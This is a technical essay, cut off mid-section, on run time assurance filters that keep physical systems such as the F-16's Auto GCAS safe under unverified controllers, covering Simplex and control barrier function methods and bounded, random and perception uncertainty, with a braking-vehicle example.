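# Run time assurance under random disturbances, worst-case disturbances and perception error

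## What run time assurance guarantees, and on what premises

Run time assurance (RTA) is a method of keeping a physical system safe when its controller has not been fully verified. A filter checks each command before it reaches the system and replaces or modifies any that would endanger safety. The controller can be a neural network, a large body of flight software, or a person.

In the F-16 fighter, run time assurance backs up a human pilot. On 5 May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell into a dive. It was flying at more than 600 knots with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). His instructor, in a second aircraft, called "recover" over the radio three times. At about the third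 call, near 9,000 feet, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), the standard tutorial on the subject, reports that the aircraft fell from 17,000 feet in under ten seconds and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system that triggered the recovery continuously compares the aircraft's predicted trajectory with a terrain profile drawn from stored elevation data. When the predicted trajectory touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it will clear the ground.

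The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. But even if the 1,670 recoveries were independent trials, they would rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 560 (at 95% confidence). For commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues, citing a 1988 circular of the US Federal Aviation Administration, give 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours, as the level at which a failure counts as "extremely improbable". The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is per recovery and the other per flight hour, but no plausible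 amount of flying would close a gap that large, which is why there is interest in a mathematical guarantee.

### The parts of the architecture

The physical system under control is the plant. The primary controller is unverified and designed for performance, and at each moment it outputs a desired command, u_des. A monitor tracks the plant's state, x, and checks whether the desired command is acceptable. The backup controller is a trusted control law that the filter can fall back on, such as the roll and pull of Auto GCAS. Decision logic then selects the command that reaches the plant, u_act. The filter as a whole is a function that takes x and u_des and returns u_act. Its designers want u_act to always be safe and to be as close to u_des as safety permits.

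The filter contains no model of how the primary controller works, and most of the appeal of RTA comes from this. Engineers can retrain or rewrite the primary controller without redoing the safety argument, and the argument gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. The burden moves to the filter. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, an account of the industry standard for RTA on aircraft, explain that the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the assurance level that the primary controller's job would have demanded. If the job calls for the highest level, so do they. The standard also requires "coverage": for every operating point of the primary controller there must be a monitor able to detect misbehaviour and a backup able to keep the aircraft safe, and where either is missing the designer has to add it or forbid operation there. (The standard has its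 own vocabulary. It calls the primary controller the complex function and the backup the recovery function.)

Interfering too much is also a problem, and avoiding it shaped the design of Auto GCAS. The developers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who expected that one false recovery would be enough for pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. So in a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they could no longer stand to wait. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Any safety margin that a designer adds for uncertainty has to come out of the same 1.5 seconds.

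### Safe states, and a vehicle braking before a wall

A model of the plant describes how the state x changes under a command u. In continuous time the model is a differential equation, ẋ = F(x, u). A computer that updates its command at fixed intervals uses the discrete form, x(i+1) = F(x(i), u(i)). Actuators have limits, so u must lie in a set U of admissible commands.

Safety requirements take the form of inequalities on the state, φ(x) ≥ 0. The states that satisfy all of them at this moment make up the constraint set. Being in the constraint set is a weak property, and a vehicle driving straight at a wall shows why. Let x₁ be its position, with the wall at 0 and the approach on the negative side, and let x₂ be its velocity. Then

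ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1,

in whatever units make the maximum acceleration 1. It helps to write d = −x₁ for the distance to the wall and v = x₂ for the speed towards it. The constraint set is simply d ≥ 0: the vehicle has not hit the wall.

Under full braking (u = −1) an approaching vehicle loses speed at rate 1, so it stops after a time v, and in that time it covers v²/2. It can avoid the wall exactly when

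d ≥ v²/2.

The vehicle needs a distance of 0.5 to stop from v = 1, and a distance of 2 to stop from v = 2. A vehicle at v = 1 and d = 0.4 has not yet violated any constraint, but it will hit the wall whatever the controller does, at a speed of at least about 0.45.

The safe set leaves such doomed states out. It is a subset of the constraint set in which available control can keep the system forever. The exact property is forward invariance. A set C is forward invariant under a control law if

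x(t₀) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ t₀,

which is to say that a system starting in the set never leaves it. The property belongs to the plant and the control law together. The states with d ≥ v²/2 form a forward invariant set under full braking, and obviously not under full acceleration. Where at least one admissible control law makes a set forward invariant, the set is control invariant, and the largest control invariant subset of the constraint set has the name viability kernel. No filter can do better than the viability kernel, since outside it no command helps.

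For the vehicle, Hobbs and colleagues write the viability kernel as the set where h(x) ≥ 0, with

h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² if x₂ > 0, and h(x) = −x₁ if x₂ ≤ 0.

The upper line repeats the braking condition, 2d − v² ≥ 0. The lower line applies to a vehicle that is standing still or backing away, which only has to be on the right side of the wall.

### The Simplex filter

A Simplex filter switches between the primary and the backup controller and never mixes the two. The idea dates from the 1990s, and Lui Sha later summed it up as using simplicity to control complexity. In discrete time, with a safe set C that is forward invariant under the backup law u_b, the filter goes through the following steps at every update:

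1. It reads the current state x and the desired command u_des.
2. It computes the state that would come next under that command, x_cand = F(x, u_des).
3. If x_cand lies in C, it passes u_des on unchanged.
4. If not, it applies the backup command u_b(x).

The guarantee is that a system starting in C stays in C for all time, whatever the primary controller does. The proof is an induction over time steps. Suppose x(i) is in C. If the filter passed u_des, then x(i+1) is the very state x_cand that it has just found to be in C. If the filter applied the backup, then x(i+1) is in C because C is forward invariant under u_b. Either way x(i+1) is in C, and the same argument applies to the next step. Since C is a subset of the constraint set, the system never violates a safety requirement. ∎

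The proof makes no assumption about where u_des comes from, so it holds whether the controller that produces u_des works well, is broken, or is under an adversary's control.

Hobbs and colleagues simulate the vehicle from rest at d = 1.75, with an update every 0.1 seconds and a primary controller that always commands full acceleration. The filter's decisions can be worked out by hand. It allows the command for thirteen steps, which brings the vehicle to v = 1.3 and d = 0.905, with a stopping distance of 0.845. A fourteenth step of acceleration would give v = 1.4 and d = 0.77, with a stopping distance of 0.98, so the filter rejects the command and brakes. One step later the vehicle is at v = 1.2 and d = 0.78, with a stopping distance of 0.72. The slack, which is d minus the stopping distance, is still 0.06 because full braking reduces both by the same amount.

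But the primary controller keeps commanding acceleration, and once the vehicle has slowed to v = 0.2, the small slack is enough for one more step of acceleration. The filter allows that step and then brakes again. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out actuators and annoys passengers. It is one reason to latch the filter, so that the backup keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS latches in this way, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

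### Formula or simulation

Step 3 requires testing whether a state is in C. If the designer has a function h like the one above, the safe set is explicit and the test is to check the sign of h. Finding such a function is hard. Lyapunov functions and numerical reachability calculations work for particular classes of system, but these methods scale badly with the number of state variables, and the sets they find can be much smaller than the viability kernel.

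A formula of this kind is impractical for an F-16 over mountains, so Auto GCAS uses simulation instead. An implicit safe set consists of the states from which a simulated run of the backup controller stays in the constraint set throughout and ends in a small backup set C_b. The designer chooses a C_b that is easily seen to be forward invariant under the backup law. For the vehicle, C_b can be the set of all states before the wall in which the vehicle stands still or moves away from the wall. At each update the filter computes x_cand as before, simulates N steps of the backup law from there, and accepts u_des only if the simulated trajectory meets both conditions.

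The invariance proof carries over almost unchanged. If a state passes this test, then so does the state one backup step later, because the rest of its trajectory has already passed and the one new point at the end lies in C_b, which is forward invariant. A finite simulation thus gives a guarantee for all time. For continuous systems this guarantee has a small gap, since a simulation checks the trajectory only at sampled instants and the real system might leave the constraint set between them. Finer sampling or a slightly tightened constraint set fixes this.

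What a designer saves offline comes back as computation in flight. A large backup set needs only short simulations; a small one needs long ones, and a long simulation is more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model. (Anyone implementing these tests from the tutorial should use its algorithm listings. Two activation conditions in Hobbs and colleagues' running text have the inequality the wrong way round, and read literally they would call the backup deep inside the safe set.)

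### The active set invariance filter

An active set invariance filter makes the smallest change to the desired command that satisfies a safety inequality, so it can brake partially rather than only at full force or not at all. It still needs an explicit or implicit safe set, and its usual form also requires a plant in which the command enters linearly, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Let the safe set be the states with h(x) ≥ 0. To keep the state inside, it is enough that h does not decrease when it is exactly zero. (This is Nagumo's theorem, from 1942, and it needs some smoothness conditions.) A requirement that applies only on the boundary is useless to a computer, though, because a boundary has no thickness and the state will rarely sit precisely on it. So the filter imposes a condition everywhere in the safe set:

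∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate of change of h. The inequality therefore allows h to fall, at a rate of up to α(h), and this permitted rate shrinks to nothing as h approaches zero. If at every state in the safe set some admissible command satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function.

At each update, the filter takes x and u_des, computes the coefficients of the inequality at x, and finds the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² subject to the inequality. This is a small quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. If u_des already satisfies the inequality, the solution is u_des.

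For the approaching vehicle h = 2d − v², and its rate of change is −2v(1 + u). With the simple choice α(h) = h the inequality becomes

u ≤ h/(2v) − 1.

Full braking always satisfies it, because the rate of change of h is zero at u = −1. So h is a valid control barrier function here. The distance d alone would not be one, because its rate of change is −v, which the filter cannot change directly by adjusting u. The table compares the two filters for a vehicle at v = 1 whose primary controller commands full acceleration. The Simplex filter updates every 0.1 seconds.

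| Distance d | h | Active set invariance filter applies | Simplex filter applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The Simplex filter allows full acceleration down to a distance of 0.71 and then brakes hard. The active set invariance filter starts reducing acceleration at 2.5. A steeper α would make it intervene later and more abruptly.

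With an implicit safe set, the filter imposes such an inequality at each sampled point of the simulated backup trajectory, plus one at its end. It must also compute how those points change with the present state, which requires a smooth backup law and more computation. The explicit version is the only variant in the tutorial that needs no backup controller for its guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having one, in case something unmodelled pushes the state out of the safe set and the optimisation has no solution.

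### What the proof takes for granted

Three premises carry the guarantee, apart from the obvious one that the system has to start inside the safe set.

The model F must be exact, because the proof assumes that the plant will be in the computed state x_cand one step later. Friction, wind, worn tyres and computing delays all make the real state differ from x_cand. At v = 1, if the brakes respond 0.1 seconds later than the model assumes, the vehicle travels 0.1 farther than predicted, which is more than the filter's margin of 0.06 in the worked example.

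The guarantee assumes that the filter has the true state x. In practice, the filter evaluates F and h at an estimate of x, which comes from sensors or, for Auto GCAS, from navigation instruments and a terrain database. If the estimate places the vehicle farther from the wall than it is, the filter may approve a command that is safe at the estimated position but unsafe at the true one. Practical systems monitor for outright sensor failures, which is a different problem from an estimate that is somewhat wrong.

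The backup must also be valid, meaning that it can keep the system in the safe set with the actuators it has. Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle, as The Aviationist points out, so it may be unable to perform a good recovery that needs less power, and the student in May 2016 was diving in full afterburner. This premise can be relaxed if the filter simulates its backup, because the filter can store the last trajectory that passed the test and follow it whenever the backup fails to produce a new one. The backup then doesn't always have to find a way out, and even an unverified neural network can propose the trajectories. But following the stored trajectory still requires an accurate model and a known state, so the guarantee depends more heavily on the other two premises.

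Near the boundary of the safe set, even a small violation of any one premise can make the system leave the set. This is a concern because pilots want a filter that interferes as little as possible, and such a filter lets the system go right up to the boundary.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The ways in which the model and the state can be wrong call for different mathematics. Much confusion comes from running them together.

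A nondeterministic system has a disturbance w that may take any value in a known bounded set W, with no probabilities assigned: x(i+1) = F(x(i), u(i), w(i)), with w(i) ∈ W. For example, the vehicle might be on a slope whose steepness is unknown but stays below some limit. The next state could then be any point in a set, so the filter can't test just a single point.

In a stochastic system the equation looks the same, but w is drawn from a probability distribution. For example, w might represent gusts of wind with known statistics instead of a slope. The next state then has a distribution too, so it has some probability of being safe. The same physical disturbance can be described either way. An engineer who has measured gusts for years may treat them as random, while one who knows only the strongest gust on record may prefer a bound.

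Perception error is the difference between the true state and the estimate that the filter gets from its sensors. Like a disturbance, it can have a bound, a distribution, or both. But while a disturbance makes only the system's future state uncertain, perception error makes its current state uncertain, so the filter cannot even determine whether the system is in the safe set now.

"Nondeterministic" has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. Nagarajan and colleagues list mitigating "non-deterministic or unexpected behavior" from functions with advanced software methods as a benefit of RTA, and one of the standard's worked examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. In this sense, engineers call learned software nondeterministic because they cannot predict what it will do. Such unpredictability in the primary controller does not affect the Simplex proof, which holds for any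 u_des. Uncertainty in the plant or in the state estimate invalidates the proof.

The standard tutorial's section on uncertainty assumes that the disturbance lies in a known bounded set. For that case, it develops both an explicit filter, which uses robust control barrier functions, and an implicit one, which computes all the states the system could reach. The tutorial includes only a single citation on stochastic systems, in a list of extensions, and has no theorem that bounds the probability of leaving the safe set. It also has no theory for estimation error. Its filter algorithms take the current state as a known input, and it mentions state estimates only in passing, in sidebars on reinforcement learning and a related control scheme. It discusses missed detections and false alarms and says that designers must study which rates are acceptable, but it gives no way to calculate either rate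 from a sensor's error.

That omission matters because a regulator who applies the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ is asking for a probability. The conclusion of the invariance proof is certain if its premises hold, but the proof cannot be used to determine how likely they are to hold hour after hour.

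## Worst-case disturbances with a known bound

Suppose that the vehicle in the braking example is on a road whose slope the filter does not know. A downhill slope pushes the vehicle towards the wall, and the designer knows only that the push never exceeds 0.2, a fifth of what the brakes can do. The velocity equation becomes

ẋ₂ = u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2.

If the road has the steepest downhill slope the bound allows all the way, full braking slows the vehicle at a rate of 0.8. The vehicle covers v²/(2 × 0.8) before it stops, so the safe set shrinks to the states with d ≥ v²/1.6. At v = 1, the required distance rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

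The ordinary Simplex filter fails on this road. The vehicle again starts from rest at d = 1.75, with w = 0.2 throughout and a primary controller that always commands full acceleration. The filter predicts with the flat-road model and starts braking at v = 1.32 and d = 1.02, where that model gives a stopping distance of 0.87. The true stopping distance is 1.09, so the vehicle hits the wall at a speed of about 0.32. A filter that tests each command against the steepest slope starts braking at v = 1.2 and d = 1.15 and stops in a distance of 0.9.

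This second filter relies on a stronger form of invariance. A set S is robustly forward invariant under a control law if

x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀ and for every disturbance signal w with values in W.

"Every signal" includes one that an opponent with full knowledge of the filter might choose moment by moment. The Simplex proof still holds with one change. A desired command now leads to a set of possible next states, one for each w in W, and the filter passes the command only if all of them lie in the safe set. The induction over time steps is unchanged.

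For a general bound w̄ on the disturbance, the vehicle needs d ≥ v²/(2(1 − w̄)).

| Bound w̄ | Assured braking | Distance needed at v = 1 | Distance needed at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | none is enough | none is enough |

At w̄ = 1 the disturbance can cancel the brakes, so an approaching vehicle may never slow down, and only a vehicle that is standing still or backing away is safe. Above 1 the safe set is empty, because the assumed disturbance can overpower the brakes and push even a retreating vehicle back into the wall, whatever the filter commands.

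### From infinitely many inequalities to a few

The active set invariance filter needs a similar change. Hobbs and colleagues write the plant as ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w and require

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every w ∈ W.

If at every state in the safe set a single command u satisfies this for all w at once, h is a robust control barrier function. One command has to serve for all of them because the filter must choose u without knowing w. (The tutorial's definition allows any real u. For a plant with limited actuators, u has to come from the admissible set U.)

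When w is added to the inequality, h must change too. With the flat-road function h = 2d − v², a vehicle on the boundary would need u ≤ −1.2, which the brakes cannot deliver. We therefore use h = 1.6d − v², which describes the smaller safe set. In the worst case, this function changes at the rate −2v(1 + u), so with α(h) = h the filter's rule is again u ≤ h/(2v) − 1. At v = 1 and d = 1, this filter applies u = −0.7, while the flat-road filter applies u = −0.5.

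W contains infinitely many points, even when it is just the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and each point adds its own inequality. A quadratic program can't have infinitely many constraints. If W is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners w¹, …, w^q, it is enough to check the inequality at the corners. Any w in W is a weighted average of the corners. For a fixed x and u, the left side of the inequality is a constant plus a linear function of w, so its value at w is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. If it is non-negative at every corner, it is non-negative throughout W, so the program needs only q inequalities, one for each corner.

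A box has 8 corners in three dimensions and 1,024 in ten. In this model, however, the disturbance term doesn't involve u, so the worst corner at a given state is the same for every command. The filter can find that corner and impose a single inequality. This shortcut fails when the uncertainty multiplies the command. For example, acceleration is thrust divided by mass, so when the mass is unknown, the worst mass depends on the thrust.

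### Reachable sets in place of single trajectories

An implicit filter simulates the backup controller and checks that the trajectory ends in a backup set C_b. A disturbance makes many trajectories possible, so the filter needs the reachable set R(t; x), which contains every state the system could occupy at time t, starting from x, under some disturbance signal with values in W. A command passes if, from every state it might produce, the reachable sets under the backup controller stay in the constraint set up to a horizon T and the set at T lies inside C_b. C_b must also be robustly forward invariant under the backup controller, because otherwise the guarantee would end at T.

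Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, but a larger set that contains the exact one is enough to check safety. If every state in the larger set is safe, so is every state the system can reach. The only drawback of the overestimate is that the filter sometimes rejects a safe command.

Mixed monotonicity encloses the reachable set in a box with little computation. The method tracks only two opposite corners of the box, the lower corner p and the upper corner q. For a system with n state variables, the corners have 2n coordinates in total, which obey an ordinary differential equation with no uncertainty. One simulation of this "embedding system" bounds all trajectories under all disturbances within the known bound.

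For a plant ẋ = F(x, w), the designer has to find a decomposition function d(x, w, x̂, ŵ) with these properties:

- It equals F(x, w) when x̂ = x and ŵ = w.
- Its i-th component never decreases when any w or any x_j other than x_i increases.
- It never increases when any x̂ or ŵ increases.

The embedding system is then

ṗ = d(p, w_min, q, w_max), q̇ = d(q, w_max, p, w_min).

By construction, the i-th component of ṗ is no greater than the i-th component of the velocity of any state on the box's lower i-th face. No trajectory can therefore leave the box through that face. The same argument applies to the upper faces.

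The braking vehicle is an easy case because, under full braking, a higher speed always means more forward movement. The lower corner therefore follows the disturbance that gives the strongest braking (1.2), and the upper corner follows the one that gives the weakest (0.8). For a start at v = 1, after 1.25 time units the speed lies between −0.5 and 0, and the vehicle has advanced by between 0.3125 and 0.625. If the wall was at least 0.625 away, the whole box now lies in the backup set of vehicles that stand still or back away. The calculation gives the exact stopping distance, using four numbers instead of two. The box also contains combinations of position and speed that cannot occur, such as the longest advance with the fastest retreat. They do no harm here, but in general such combinations make the filter more cautious than it needs to be.

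Other systems take more work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example ẋ₁ = x₂² + 2, ẋ₂ = x₁. If x₂ lies between −½ and ½, x₂² is smallest in the middle of the range, not at an end, so the decomposition function needs separate cases. The function moves the box's lower edge in x₁ at a rate of 2 and its upper edge at 2.25. According to *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022), every system with a locally Lipschitz F (one whose rates of change don't jump) has a tightest decomposition function. But computing it generally means solving a non-convex optimisation problem at every step, so designers look for formulas that are good enough.

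### A spacecraft that must not point at a ring

Abate and colleagues tested the method on hardware. Their platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology floats on air bearings and turns by firing 12 cold-gas thrusters, as a spacecraft would. A laser pointer marks its axis. A person with a joystick tried to steer the laser into a ring about 18 feet away. The filter had to prevent this by keeping the laser at least 5 degrees away from the direction of the ring.

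The model has five state variables. Two describe where the axis points, and the other three are the rates of rotation ω, which follow

ω̇ = J⁻¹(−ω × Jω + u + w),

where J is the inertia matrix. The control torque u can reach ±2 newton-metres about one axis and ±0.5 about the other two. The disturbance torque w lies within ±0.02 about each axis, so it amounts to 1% of the available torque on the strong axis and 4% on the weak ones. The backup controller turns the axis away from the ring and brings it to rest, and Abate and colleagues computed its backup set offline.

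Every 0.1 seconds the filter went through these steps:

1. It took the current state and the joystick command.
2. It bounded the states reachable in 0.6 seconds if the command stayed constant.
3. From that box, it bounded the states reachable under the backup controller over a further 15 seconds.
4. It passed the command on if all the backup boxes met the angle constraint and the last one lay in the backup set, and otherwise applied the backup.

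This comes to 156 boxes per update, and computing them took about 1 millisecond, a hundredth of the time available. In the published run of about a minute, the operator repeatedly commanded unsafe turns, but the angle never exceeded 175 degrees. At one intervention, the filter predicted that the craft would return to the backup set within 11 seconds. Much of the precision came from tracking Jω instead of ω, which gave far tighter boxes.

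The experiment is good evidence that the computation is fast enough for real hardware. It is weaker evidence for the bound of 0.02, which Abate and colleagues state without deriving, and one short run would not reveal a rare disturbance that exceeds it. The look-ahead of 0.6 seconds also leaves a small gap in the argument. The test verifies a plan that applies the command for 0.6 seconds and then switches to the backup. If the next test fails 0.1 seconds later, the backup takes over at once, from a state where no test has shown the backup to be safe. Starting the backup early usually helps, but a strict proof needs either a look-ahead of exactly one update or a filter that carries out the plan it has verified.

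Methods that compute tight reachable sets for nonlinear systems are still mostly too slow to run online, and a prediction that misses its deadline gives no protection. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how the excess in each step's set carries into the next, so the filter switches to its backup too early. One remedy is a larger backup set, because the system reaches it sooner and the uncertainty has less time to grow. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the set by adding states from which the system can provably reach it, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) uses stored backup trajectories to extend the permitted region during operation. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control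 Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) applies mixed monotonicity to systems that already run a barrier filter. The filter's output comes from an optimisation and has no convenient formula, so the method approximates it with a neural network and accounts for the approximation error.

### Estimating the disturbance during operation

A worst-case filter prepares for the steepest slope even after a minute on flat road. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, address this by estimating the disturbance as the system runs. An observer runs a copy of the model beside the plant and treats the discrepancy between the two as a sign of the disturbance. Its error is at most

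e^(−λt) δ_d + (δ_v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)),

where δ_d bounds the size of the disturbance, δ_v bounds how fast it changes, and λ is the observer's gain. The first term fades with time, and the second settles at δ_v/λ.

In a test on the same vehicle and wall, with |u| ≤ 1 and a slowly varying disturbance of at most 0.08, the filter that ignored the disturbance let the vehicle through the wall. A worst-case filter kept it safe but slow, and the filter with the observer kept it safe at higher speeds. Here δ_v is 0.016, so a gain of 2, for example, would eventually cut the uncertainty about the present disturbance from 0.08 to 0.008. The filter must also allow for the disturbance changing by as much as δ_v per unit of time during the braking manoeuvre. If the disturbance is constant, the uncertainty eventually vanishes. The improvement depends on the second bound, δ_v, and on knowing the state exactly.

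*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) treats an unknown mass or drag coefficient similarly. The method starts from a range for each unknown parameter and narrows it as data arrive. Because the mass multiplies the command, the worst-case parameter values depend on the command and can't be fixed in advance, but the constraint is reformulated so that the filter still solves only a quadratic program. In the paper's simulation, a small quadrotor is about 59% heavier than modeled. The ordinary filter intervenes too late to keep it from sinking below its minimum height, while the adaptive filter keeps it above that height.

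Both methods have a weakness that their designers acknowledge. The tightened safe set may not be invariant, so the program can have no solution, and the backup controller must then take over. Learning makes the filter less restrictive, but the backup controller must still work for the full original range of disturbances or parameters.

### Who supplies the bound

According to *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025), almost all robust designs based on barrier functions require a known bound on the disturbance. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest computing the bound from simulations or test data, and Daş and colleagues name system identification, specifications and physical limits as sources for it.

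Physical limits, such as a road's steepest gradient or a delivery drone's maximum payload, are the best source for a bound. Test data are much weaker, because the largest value on record may not be the largest possible. If an engineer has measured 1,000 independent gusts from the same climate, the chance that the next one is stronger than all of them is 1 in 1,001. Reducing that chance to one in a billion from records alone would take about a billion gusts. Noise with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution has no finite bound.

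When the disturbance is another agent, the bound is an assumption about how that agent behaves. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) presents a Simplex filter for one-tenth-scale model racing cars. The filter predicts where an opponent can go by assuming that the opponent keeps its speed and direction over the short horizon, so the safety proof no longer applies if the opponent swerves.

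When the disturbance exceeds its bound, the damage depends on how close the system is to the boundary of the safe set. For example, a vehicle at v = 1 and d = 0.625 is exactly on that boundary for a filter designed for a disturbance of 0.2. If the true disturbance is 0.3, the vehicle brakes at 0.7, needs a distance of about 0.71 to stop, and hits the wall at a speed of about 0.35. With 0.1 more room, it would have stopped in time. A system that rarely comes near the boundary can therefore survive many disturbances above the bound, so a clean record is weak evidence that the bound is right.

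A large bound protects against unexpected disturbances, but it also makes the filter intervene when nothing is wrong. A bound of 0.5 doubles every stopping distance in the table, and on a flat road none of the extra distance is needed. In Auto GCAS, such a margin could use up the 1.5 seconds that pilots tolerate. Large bounds can also leave the filter's quadratic program without a solution, as *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* points out.

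That work also proposes a filter that needs no bound. It replaces the bound with a term that grows to infinity as the state approaches the edge of the safe set, so that the resistance eventually exceeds any disturbance. This can only work if the actuators can supply that resistance. The vehicle's braking is limited to 1, so no filter can protect it against a push of 1.1.

### A guarantee for a slightly larger set

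Input-to-state safety starts from a different question: if a disturbance pushes the system out of its safe set, how far out can it go? Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, observe that engineers usually deal with uncertainty by adding a buffer and have had no theory for how large to make it. In their definition, a set C, given by h(x) ≥ 0, is input-to-state safe if the larger set

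C_d = {x : h(x) + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0}

is forward invariant, for all disturbances up to some limit. In this formula ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Without a disturbance C_d is the original set, and the buffer grows with the disturbance.

A sufficient condition is that the rate of change of h is at least −λh − ι(‖d‖), where λ is a positive constant and ι is another increasing function that starts at zero. At the edge of the set, where h = −ι(‖d‖)/λ, the two terms cancel and h cannot fall further, so γ(‖d‖) = ι(‖d‖)/λ.

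Their example shows that a controller can be safe in the ordinary sense and still have no such margin. Take ẋ = −x + x²u, with the requirement x ≤ 2. The command u = 0 is safe because x then shrinks towards zero. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the command when x = 2, x grows without limit. The controller u = −x² pushes back harder as x grows, so a disturbance of size ‖d‖ can never take x beyond 2 + ‖d‖²/4, which is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1.

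For the braking vehicle, the buffer follows from the stopping distances. A flat-road filter lets the vehicle reach v = 1 at d = 0.5, and a push of 0.2 then carries it 0.125 past the line. (The theorem doesn't cover this case as it stands, because its inequality must also hold outside C, where it requires more than full braking.) This overshoot is a crash if the line is a wall, but the guarantee is useful if the line is a lane marking or is painted 0.125 in front of the wall. To choose that distance, the designer still has to know the bound of 0.2. With input-to-state safety, a larger push causes a proportionate overshoot, whereas the robust guarantee doesn't apply at all once the disturbance exceeds its bound.

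Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, applied the theory to a full-size class-8 truck, the heaviest US class. Unmodeled disturbances in the truck's actuators affected the safety guarantee, so the team measured them and designed a controller that kept the truck safe without giving up performance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that disturbances below a certain threshold can leave the original set invariant, and only larger ones require the inflated set. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) extends the approach to disturbances that the command cannot oppose directly, such as a gust that shifts a vehicle's position when the controls act only on its acceleration.

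Kolathaya and Ames call their guarantee less interesting for large disturbances, because the system may then be far inside the unsafe region. For unbounded noise, γ(‖d‖) gives no finite buffer.

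## Why random disturbances usually rule out permanent safety

Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so worst-case methods have no bound to work with. The natural replacement for forward invariance is safety with probability one for all time, or almost-sure safety:

P(x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0) = 1.

"For all t" is inside the probability, so the event covers the system's whole future. This is a much stronger requirement than being safe at any given moment with high probability, because leaving C once violates it.

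### A small risk at every step

Suppose that time is discrete and that, from every state in C, the chance of leaving in one step is at least some fixed p > 0. Then the chance of staying in C for k steps is at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. The system therefore eventually leaves C with probability one, however small p is.

The premise holds if C is bounded and each step adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size. For example, suppose a vehicle drives in a lane that extends a distance r to either side of its centre line, and each update adds a sideways disturbance with standard deviation σ. Even if the controller aims for the centre line every time, which is the best it can do, the disturbance carries the vehicle out of the lane with probability 2Φ(−r/σ) at each update, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For r = 4σ this probability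 is about 0.00006, so at ten updates a second the vehicle has about a 0.10 probability of staying in its lane for an hour. For r = 6σ it stays in its lane for 1.6 years on average, which may be good enough in practice but is not permanent. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) gives the intuition that sooner or later the tail of the distribution produces a disturbance large enough to force the system out in a single step.

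This calculation assumes unlimited steering strength, so better actuators don't help. The argument fails only if p can be zero or shrink towards zero, which can happen in several ways. If the noise is bounded, a robustly invariant set may exist, and p is then zero. If C is unbounded, the system may be able to move away from danger. For example, suppose x(i+1) = x(i) + 1 + w(i), with standard normal noise and the requirement x ≥ 0. The risk per step falls as x grows, which it tends to do, and from x = 3 the chance that it ever falls below 0 is at most e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. The noise can also stop affecting the system. Gusts do not move a vehicle that is parked with its brakes on, so all of the risk comes before it parks.

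### A false theorem

In continuous time the standard model of noise is Brownian motion, W. Its change over a time t is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance t, and changes over separate intervals are independent. The plant becomes

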